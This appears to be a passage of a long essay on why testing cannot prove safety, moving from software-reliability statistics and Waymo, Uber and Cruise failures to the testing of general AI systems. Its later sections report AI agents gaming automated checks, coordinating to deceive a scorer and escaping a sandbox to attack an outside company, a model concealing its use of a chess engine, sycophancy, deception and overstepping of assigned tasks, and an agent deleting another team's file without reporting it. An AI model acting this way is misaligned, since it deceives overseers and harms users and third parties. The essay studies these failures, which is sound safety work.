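*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, while its crash rate per mile fell. When the rate is falling, an average over the whole period makes the taxis look worse than they now are. If the rate began to rise, the earlier, safer miles would keep the average down and hide the change for some time.

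Driving conditions matter as much as the number of miles. None of the cities in Waymo's figures gets much snow, so 271.3 million miles there reveal very little about how its cars would drive in snow. The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the general problem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), pointing out that a program's reliability depends on its environment. They knew of no way to calculate reliability in one environment from measurements in another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress that an environment puts on software.

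The software changes too. Waymo combines the miles of all its versions because each version alone has too few. This is common in car safety research, but it means that the current version has driven only part of the recorded distance. Suppose a version stays in use for eight weeks at 4 million miles a week. If it causes no serious crashes in those 32 million miles, the upper limit on its serious crash rate is 0.09 per million miles, less than half the human benchmark. If it causes no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate is 9.4 per 100 million miles, more than eight times the human rate. To conclude more than this, an engineer has to assume that the new version resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming this too easily, because a faulty repair can do unlimited damage to a program's reliability, and only a long run without failures can show that a repair was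 sound.

The least obvious assumption is that failures are independent. Crashes by a thousand human drivers are mostly unrelated, but a thousand taxis run the same software and may all make the same mistake at once. Each day counts as only one trial for a fleet-wide failure like this, however many miles the taxis drive. Five years without one would put the upper limit on its rate at about one in 600 days. A bigger fleet would add miles without lowering this limit, and would make any such failure worse.

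### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met these limits in aviation well before they met them in self-driving cars. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

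In a 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability. They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running side by side would need 114 years, and a test that stopped at the first failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

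Fixing bugs improves a program, but it does not solve this problem. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In one control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

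Butler and Finelli extended such a trend using an experiment in which researchers had removed bugs from six programs. They assumed that each program would keep improving at the same pace. To reach the aviation standard, programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs from the first program, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. For the other programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

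Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion, and showing that the system is this reliable wouldn't require a million years of testing. At one input per second, the system would have about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, that chance could be as high as about 1%.

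Experiments have not supported the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In the best-known experiment, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs each, and they failed together far more often than independent programs would have. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard, so an input that defeats one team's program is more likely to defeat another's. Watching for joint failures cannot confirm independence either. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a joint failure would probably not occur during a 100-year test, but that rate would still be far too high for an aircraft.

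Littlewood and Strigini also work out how confident a failure-free test should make someone who has no prior opinion about a program. If the program runs for *t* hours without failing, that person should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours. To expect even odds of a billion more hours, they would need to have seen a billion already. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as experience with very similar programs, and the test then contributes little to the conclusion.

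Extremely reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the American telephone network, whose switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service a year until a large outage in January 1990. They point out that people learned how reliable the switches were from years of using them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard *IEC 61508* also accepts that ultra-high reliability is very hard to show by testing.

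Butler and Finelli calculate, however, that a program that has to respond only once a day could pass the same test in about 16 months if each trial took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. A self-driving car is harder to test than a once-a-day program because it responds to the road many times a second. Its makers have an easier task than aircraft designers mainly because their safety benchmark is much lower. Human drivers cause injuries often enough that a large fleet could show a lower injury rate within a few years.

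### A failure that can happen only once

The 3/*n* formula for a clean record can be used without observing any failures, so in principle it could apply to a failure that nobody would survive. But it requires many similar trials, and developers have none before they first give a superintelligent system global reach. The number of trials, *n*, is then zero, so the formula sets no limit on the risk.

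Developers also could not collect the trials safely with a superintelligence. They would need about 3 million uses without a catastrophe to show that the risk was below one in a million per use. If the true risk were one in a thousand, a catastrophe would almost certainly happen before they reached that number.

Developers could instead treat earlier AI systems as the trials. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a similar case, in which a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* and an observer had no opinion of it beforehand. The observer should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes this is 21/22, which leaves about a 4.5% chance of failure, so 20 successes prove little by themselves. Someone who began with good independent reasons for confidence would calculate a lower chance of failure, which is why the 4.5% should not be read as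 an estimate of the danger. The formula also assumes that the 21st system resembles the first 20, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

Suppose the failure rate can change, and let *r*(*x*) be the rate at mile *x*. The chance of a clean record is then exp(−*R*), where *R* is the sum of *r*(*x*) over every mile so far. A clean record therefore limits *R* to about 3, but *R* doesn't include future miles. For a taxi, engineers can use past miles to predict future ones because tomorrow's streets and software will be much like today's. An AI system that could do serious harm only after gaining some new ability or access would have a failure rate near zero until then, and its clean record up to that point would look the same whether the later rate was negligible or high. Butler and Finelli mention a version of this problem in a footnote,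 where they write that if a program's chance of failure varies over a mission, testers must estimate it separately for each stage, which takes even more testing than estimating a constant rate.

Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty about self-driving cars to remain no matter how their makers tested them. They recommended pilot studies, and regulations that could change as evidence came in. Their advice works only if people can recover from the early failures.

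## Failures that testing missed and why they could be repaired

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's taxis drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into freeway lanes that construction crews had closed. Waymo's testing did not prevent these failures. They are unusually well documented because a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and fix it. This process is called a *recall*, although a self-driving taxi can get new software without returning to a workshop.

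### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo taxi driving around a stopped bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its notice announcing the investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), says there had probably been earlier incidents, since Waymo's cars had already driven more than 100 million miles.

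In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the fault to software released on 20 August 2025, which changed how the taxis predicted the intentions of other road users. The taxis already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, this feature sometimes caused a taxi that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that it was in the way and drive on. The first 100 million miles could not have exposed the fault because it did not exist yet.

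Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then the fault had led to 12 known citations but no collisions. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The 50,000 driverless miles that California now requires before a commercial service would have had about a 4% chance of producing one. Citations surely undercount the incidents, but even if incidents were ten times as common as citations, a test of that length would have missed them about two-thirds of the time.

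Waymo filed the recall in December 2025, after finishing the update. By then, the Austin school district had counted 19 violations. Five came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about its software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because some taxis may still have been running the old software.

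An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 is more informative. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A taxi stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus with its stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November repair may have worked as intended, since the taxi did stop and wait. But the taxi then made the same illegal manoeuvre for a different reason, which a change to the prediction software could not have fixed.

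NHTSA opened a second inquiry on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the repair had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has had no school-bus citation since March. That could mean later changes helped, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it.

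### A flooded road

The recall over flooded roads followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty taxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross but slowed the car without stopping it. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for four years.

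Waymo's engineers had anticipated floods and had simulated one by February. The taxi in April recognised the water, but the engineers had not made sure that the car would stop on a faster road.

Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its taxis away from faster roads where flooding was likely. This reduced the operational design domain but left the fault in the software. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report once it could describe one. Until it has one, safety on flooded roads depends on how well Waymo can predict where they will flood.

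### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has tried several times to keep its taxis out of freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six taxis in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the taxis responded to closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may not have recognised the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding another hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to the freeways on 25 June.

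This repair did not prevent further incidents either. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's taxis were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated the software so that the taxis would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three taxis drove into lanes that crews had marked off with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents.

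On 5 November, three Waymo taxis entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a taxi on Interstate 280 tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. A video of the incident spread widely. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the department thought earlier corrections had failed to stop the incursions. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in every city, including those outside California.

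On 19 November Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet, but did not yet have a final remedy. To get the ban lifted, it must show California that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways.

Waymo filed another recall the same day, over police hand signals. A taxi had followed an officer's directions at a junction, something briefly blocked the officer from view, and there was a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had already finished updating the software on 6 November.

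### Uber and Cruise

Two older cases did far more harm. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The operator in the car was looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown, and each time it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict where she was going. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber stopped its road tests and resumed them nine months later in Pittsburgh, with revised software and two operators in each car.

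On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change this behaviour.

The company's handling of the information did more lasting damage. Cruise employees played the video to officials but did not tell them about the dragging, and poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing it. Cruise also left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise later admitted submitting a false report and paid a criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. The software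 fault was probably easy to correct, but regulators could not oversee a company that left the dragging out of its account of the crash.

### Why these failures are hard to predict

Missy Cummings, an automation expert who advised NHTSA on safety, argued in IEEE Spectrum that the failures of the AI in self-driving cars are inherently hard to predict. Driving software learns from labelled examples of cars, pedestrians and trees and makes a statistical guess about each new scene. The examples can't include everything a car will meet, and small differences can change the guess. A car may behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun.

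One of her examples is a Cruise taxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Many experts had thought such a crash was nearly impossible for a car with lidar, radar and cameras. Cruise explained that the software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where the back of this one would be, and had rejected the lidar data that showed where it actually was. An engineer who checked only whether the sensors could detect a bus would have found nothing wrong.

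The Waymo cases support Cummings, with a qualification. Anyone could list school buses, floods, roadworks and police officers as things a driver has to deal with, but Waymo's engineers also needed to know what the software would do in each case, which depended on how its parts worked together. The school-bus fault came from a combination of two features, and some of the freeway incidents may have happened because avoiding one hazard took priority over avoiding another.

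Combinations of rules quickly become too numerous to check. If a car followed just 100 separate rules, engineers would have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three to examine. Software that learns from examples has no list of rules, so engineers can't count the combinations this way.

Still, some of the missed failures were predictable. A careful reviewer could have asked what Uber's software would do about a person crossing in the middle of a block. Cummings considers testing, especially in the real world, the key to reducing such errors. She does not conclude that self-driving cars should be banned, but she wants regulators to set limits instead of leaving the companies to police themselves.

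### What made repair possible

Each failure could harm only people near the car. Herzberg's death was irreversible, but investigators could still study the crash, Arizona could suspend Uber's tests, and Uber could change its software. Most of the Waymo incidents injured nobody, so the company could learn from them with little harm to others.

People could also see what had gone wrong. The cars drive on public streets, where any witness can see a taxi pass an extended stop sign, and the bus in the January incident had its own cameras to record drivers who failed to stop. Waymo's monitoring found the first school-bus case, but a television report prompted the federal investigation. Because there were several independent ways to notice a fault, the public did not have to rely entirely on the company. This mattered in the Cruise case, where regulators could challenge the company's account only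 after they had seen the rest of the video.

Waymo owns its taxis, so it could stop or restrict them without persuading thousands of private owners. Within a day, it limited driving near possible floods. Taxis that could not use freeways could still take other streets, so stopping freeway trips was less disruptive than ending the service.

The company could also update the software in every car, and it took only 12 days to install the school-bus repair throughout the fleet. The August release had spread the fault to the whole fleet in the same way. Fast updates make it easier to recover from a mistake, but they can also quickly put a new one in every car.

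Finally, an outside authority could insist on a repair. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, how the company had learned of each incident and what had caused it. It also asked for video starting at least 30 seconds before each possible violation. If Waymo failed to answer fully, it could face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. In November 2026, California went further and took away the company's access to freeways. Waymo earns money from every trip, so it has a reason to believe that its latest repair is good enough, but California did not have to accept its judgement.

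All five conditions have limits even for cars. Witnesses miss things, regulators act late and repairs fail. But as long as the conditions hold, a failed repair leads to another attempt.

### Correction and foresight

These cases suggest that self-driving cars become safe more because engineers can correct failures cheaply and repeatedly than because they foresee them. If each attempt to repair a fault independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance that the fault remains is 50% after one attempt and 0.5⁵, or about 3%, after five. The engineers are equally skilled in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number of attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because engineers may repeat a misunderstanding or learn from the last failure, but more chances to correct a fault will usually help.

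Experienced engineers, working on a narrow task with an excellent simulator, still needed several attempts to keep cars out of lanes marked with cones. Foresight was not enough for cars, so developers of a superintelligent system have less reason to hope that more foresight will be enough for them. If the system's first serious failure left nobody able to correct it, they could not repair it and try again, as the car engineers did.

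Defenders of testing can reply that these cases are a biased sample. A fault that engineers find before release never becomes a recall, so the public record contains only what they missed. Waymo's taxis have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. The company can't have learned to prevent all the missing crashes by studying the few that happened, so its engineers must have removed most of the danger in other ways, much of it before the cars carried passengers. In most of the failures that remained, the cars broke traffic rules but injured nobody.

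This reply is largely right, and Waymo does not simply release dangerous cars and repair them afterwards. But much of the work before release was also trial and error, in simulators and in cars with operators on board. Some of the safety, such as the backup brakes, came from foresight alone. Much of the rest came from what engineers learned from failures that could do little harm but were similar enough to the dangerous ones to be informative.

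Developers of general AI models also have many recoverable failures to learn from. Whether this experience could prepare them for a superintelligent system depends on how closely the recoverable failures resemble catastrophic ones, and on how much of the system's possible behaviour tests can cover.

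## Whether test scenarios can cover an open-ended system

A driving simulator needs a model of the car's surroundings, a supply of situations to put the car in, and a measure of failure. Engineers can provide all three fairly well because a self-driving taxi has a limited job. An AI system that writes software, advises a government, runs a company or does research has a much broader one. The first premise of the argument about testing is that a car meets only a limited range of situations. The importance of this premise depends on how much harder each part of the simulator is to build for a general system.

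### Surroundings that react

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard compares a self-driving car's model of the world with a passenger's. The car may measure its distance from a stop sign as 9.31 metres, more precisely than any passenger could, but the passenger understands the street well enough to take over. At her office, she deals with rooms, documents and customers that the car has no information about. The car's model is a small part of hers, so people can design and check it. It also can't represent an action such as manipulating the public, so the car can't choose such an action.

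Hibbard then imagines a company whose AI system talks to everyone through personal assistants and learns from those conversations how ideas spread and who influences whom. Nobody could understand a model of billions of people's relationships, let alone design it, so nobody could build in detailed safeguards like the car's. Testers would have much the same difficulty, because a realistic simulator would need a comparable model of society.

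The simulated people would also have to react as real ones do. Suppose an AI system sets prices for a chain of supermarkets. A simulator could use last year's sales to estimate how many more loaves the chain would sell if bread cost 10% less. But rival shops would cut their prices too, suppliers would ask for new terms, and some customers would start waiting for the next discount. A simulated driver has to behave realistically for about ten seconds, whereas these reactions continue for months and affect one another. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. Patterns in past data can break down when a government changes its policy, because people adapt to the new one. An AI adviser to a finance ministry would face this problem with almost every recommendation.

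A simulator for testing an AI system's research would need to contain the answers already. For example, it could show whether a new drug cures a disease only if its programmers knew the biology that the research was meant to discover. Software work is easier to test, because testers can give the system real code on a real computer that is disconnected from the network.

The surroundings also increasingly include other AI systems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that could cheat to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so if the record showed that the cheat had succeeded. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A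 developer who tested these agents one at a time could have concluded that they were mostly honest.

### Situations and actions that nobody listed

In engineering, an *edge case* is a situation at the limit of what a system must handle, such as heavy rain at night for a taxi that has to drive both in the rain and in the dark. The term makes sense only if someone has stated the limits. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker wrote in 2016 that nobody knew what it could mean for a general intelligence, or which data a standard test would use. Nor did anyone know what testers should expect to see once the system was running, including whether anything would change at once, whether the effects would appear nearby or in distant parts of the world, and whether they might come too quickly for anyone to notice.

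Developers can answer some of these questions by giving a general model a narrow job. If it only processes invoices, an invoice in two currencies is an edge case, and the developers can restrict what the model can do with the company's money. This works as long as the restrictions hold and people use the model only for invoices. But much of the commercial appeal of general models is that customers can use them for things the developers never considered.

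Yampolskiy and Spellchecker expect a general system to have all the failure modes of narrow systems, plus others that arise from combining its skills. For example, a program that only writes persuasive letters can't steal money by itself, and neither can one that only makes payments its owner approves. A system with both abilities could persuade its owner to approve a fraudulent payment.

The main obstacle to testing a general system is that no tester can write a list of options that covers everything it might do, and importance sampling can't make up for an action that is missing from the simulator. The number of possible actions is a lesser problem. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, but Feng and colleagues coped with an astronomical number of traffic sequences because a list of 33 options covered every move.

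In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skill on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that the agents were supposed to work on in isolation. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. Agents also escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A program that only checks whether each agent has solved its task would not have detected the bulletin board.

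### Deciding what counts as a failure

A computer can detect a crash, but whether a general system has failed is often a matter of judgement. Suppose an AI adviser recommends that a health ministry close three small hospitals and spend the money on vaccination. Fewer people die overall, but a few die on longer ambulance journeys. Two ministers could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the advice was good. The effects might also take ten years to appear, so a simulator would have to predict ten years of politics and medicine to score one recommendation.

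Testers often use something a computer can check instead, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. An AI system may then satisfy the check without doing the job, which is called *reward hacking*. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker list some early examples. One program learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles around its target, and another paused a game to avoid losing.

Even counting these cases is difficult. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that testers usually rely on human inspection or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants opportunities to cheat in the tasks, so that a program can reliably detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count of planted cheats dependable, but people or AI judges still have to find any others.

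Cheating can also make a test overstate what a model can do. A model that appears to have completed a difficult task may only have exploited a weakness in how testers set up the task. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that cheating could become a larger threat if more capable models are also better at finding new ways to cheat.

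### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

Nobody can reliably predict the moves of a much better chess player, because anyone who could would play just as well by making those moves. Likewise, people can't foresee everything an AI system will do if it is much better than they are at law, business or hacking. Hibbard quotes the writer Vernor Vinge, who called the arrival of such systems an "opaque wall across the future". Yampolskiy and Spellchecker suggest that a person could play the part of the AI in some tests while AI is at the human level, but they see no way to do this for a system far beyond that level.

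That goes too far, because people can sometimes predict a result without predicting the actions that lead to it. A weak chess player has little idea what move a strong engine will make next but can be almost certain that the engine will win. Some properties of an advanced system may be testable in the same way. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, however strange the idea behind it, and an engineer can confirm that a machine has no network connection without knowing what software it will run.

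The prediction about the chess engine relies on knowing the engine's aim, which its programmers wrote into the software. Developers of a language model shape its behaviour through training, and they can't simply read its aims from the finished model. If they don't know what a much more capable system is aiming at, predicting that it will succeed gives them no reassurance.

The tester also has to describe the desired result completely. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), OpenAI's Astra model was told to play chess against a top program as a test of its ability. It won 19 games and drew one, but it used a chess engine in all 20 and never disclosed this in its final answer. A tester who had predicted that Astra would win would have been right, but would have learned nothing about how well it could play by itself.

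Hoang thought the instructions were ambiguous, since a model trained to use tools might count those tools as part of its ability. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own reasoning, Astra did not use the engine in any of five games, and lost. The original test was partly at fault. But testers have to notice an ambiguity before they can remove it, and this one was noticed because someone checked how the model had won. Five games are also too few to show that the definition solved the problem completely. If Astra still used the engine in 45% of games, it would have a 5% chance of playing five games without it.

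Testers can sometimes check a restriction instead of relying on a full description. Showing that a system can't send data out of a building is much easier than showing that its advice is good. But a restriction covers only the routes it blocks, so a system with no network connection could still affect a whole country if ministers followed its advice.

Even a good prediction about results can fail occasionally. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo won four of its five games against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker include the game it lost in their list of AI failures. Losing one game in five hardly matters in Go, but one failure in five would matter a great deal if a failure could not be undone.

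### What tests of today's models have missed and caught

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company's tests missed the problem. The new version generally did well on standard sets of questions, including those about behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the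 update.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on the company's forum, a user complained that the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

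OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had combined to cause the fault. One of them rewarded the model when users gave its answers a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Waymo's school-bus fault also came from a combination of features that each worked on their own.

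The trial involved real people using the real product, so unrealistic test conditions can't explain the mistake. OpenAI measured whether users liked the answers, and sycophancy tends to make people like answers more. A trial with ten times as many users would have given the same misleading result with greater precision. OpenAI's staff had already discussed sycophancy, but the company had no measure of it when it decided to release the model.

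OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. The model deceived people more than earlier models did and was more likely to go beyond its assigned task. Jackson praises the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it.

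In this case, the tests revealed a fault before the public could use the model. Together, this case and the GPT-4o case show that *q*, the chance that tests find a failure mode in time, is above zero and below one for today's models. They can't narrow *q* much further. To estimate it, researchers would have to know how many failure modes the tests missed, including those nobody has found yet.

### What 25 scenarios can show

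In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan opened the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One of its 17 sets of tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Researchers have run it on 20 models, with 25 scenarios for each. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

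Faisal reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The individual figures are imprecise. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be due to chance. The tests can therefore distinguish models that rarely cheat from those that often do, and prove that a failure mode exists. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train their models on them.

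A low score is much weaker evidence of how a model behaves outside the 25 scenarios. Suppose a model always cheats in a small share of the kinds of situation it could meet, and never in the others. If testers chose their scenarios at random, the chance that they would see no cheating would be as follows.

| Share of situations in which the model cheats | Chance that 25 scenarios miss it | Chance that 250 scenarios miss it |
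|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7% | almost zero |
| 1 in 100 | 78% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 78% |

Gray Swan repeats each version of a scenario five times, which shows how consistently a model behaves in it. The repeats don't reduce the chances in the table, because they add no new kinds of situation. Testers choose scenarios where they expect trouble, rather than at random. This makes them more likely to find the kinds of cheating they have in mind, but does little to expose other kinds.

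Good results for one hazard may not carry over to another. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google's newest models were among the best at resisting *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The title of Cawley (2026) gives the usual reason to care about small offences: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Honesty on such tasks is much weaker evidence that a model has no larger problems, because the model may behave differently when it has more to gain.

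Reports from users give some idea of how many failures fall outside a test for cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which an AI program sorted into overlapping categories. The program labelled only 6% of them "reward hacking". The two most common labels, at about 43% each, were "overeagerness" and "other misalignment", a catch-all for behaviour that no specific label describes. Nobody has verified these complaints, and the people who post them don't represent all users. The labels also differ from Gray Swan's, which would count some overeager behaviour as cheating. Still, the heavy use of a catch-all label suggests that failures are hard to list in advance, because the people who chose the categories could look at failures that had already happened, while someone writing tests beforehand has to guess.

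### Testing in simulated worlds

Testers who can't list every situation could instead build an artificial world and let situations arise in it, as Hibbard proposed in 2014. First, an AI system that is not allowed to act observes people dealing with many safe, human-level AI assistants and learns a model of the world. Testers then place a proposed AI design in that model and run the simulation until a set date. They explore the simulated future on a map, moving backwards and forwards in time, and calculate statistics such as people's health and wealth. They repeat the simulation many times because chance affects each run.

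Hibbard intends these simulations to show what kind of world the AI system would try to bring about, and does not expect them to predict the future accurately. This is like predicting that a chess engine will win without predicting its moves. Testers look only after a run has finished, because an AI system that had worked out that its world was simulated might use the simulation to offer them a bribe, such as serving their interests in the real world if they altered the simulated one in its favour. An offer they see only after the run comes too late to help the system.

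As a further safeguard, Hibbard defines the system's goals entirely in terms of the simulated world, so that it has no reason to behave well just to get out. This makes the test safer but less informative, because a deployed system must have goals about the real world, and that difference could affect its behaviour. The simulated world is also hard to check. It would be a model that an AI system had learned, and Hibbard himself argues that advanced systems will learn models too complex for people to understand.

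In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), Cannell notes that engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulations, and proposes testing AI systems the same way, by raising them in sealed, low-technology simulated worlds. These worlds might have magic instead of machines, and their inhabitants would have no concept of computers or simulations. Panels of people would watch how the systems treated one another and score them for altruism. In one final test, a system that had gained supreme power would have to choose between keeping it forever and giving up its own life to bring everyone else back from the dead.

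The systems must not suspect that anyone is judging them. Hiding the computers is not enough, because a system that believed in a god who rewards the good might behave well only for the reward. Cannell therefore wants designers to give these worlds religions without moral judgement, or with rules that have little to do with kindness. Today's developers face the same difficulty when models recognise tests.

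Cannell's method also depends on keeping dangerous knowledge from the systems being tested. He accepts that a moderately superhuman system that had absorbed much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation could be hard to contain, and he recommends against trying. But today's leading models learn from vast amounts of internet text. To use the method, developers would have to raise systems from scratch in simulated worlds, find a design that reliably produced altruistic ones, and then train a new system of the same design on real data. The system people used would share the tested design but would not itself have been through the simulations.

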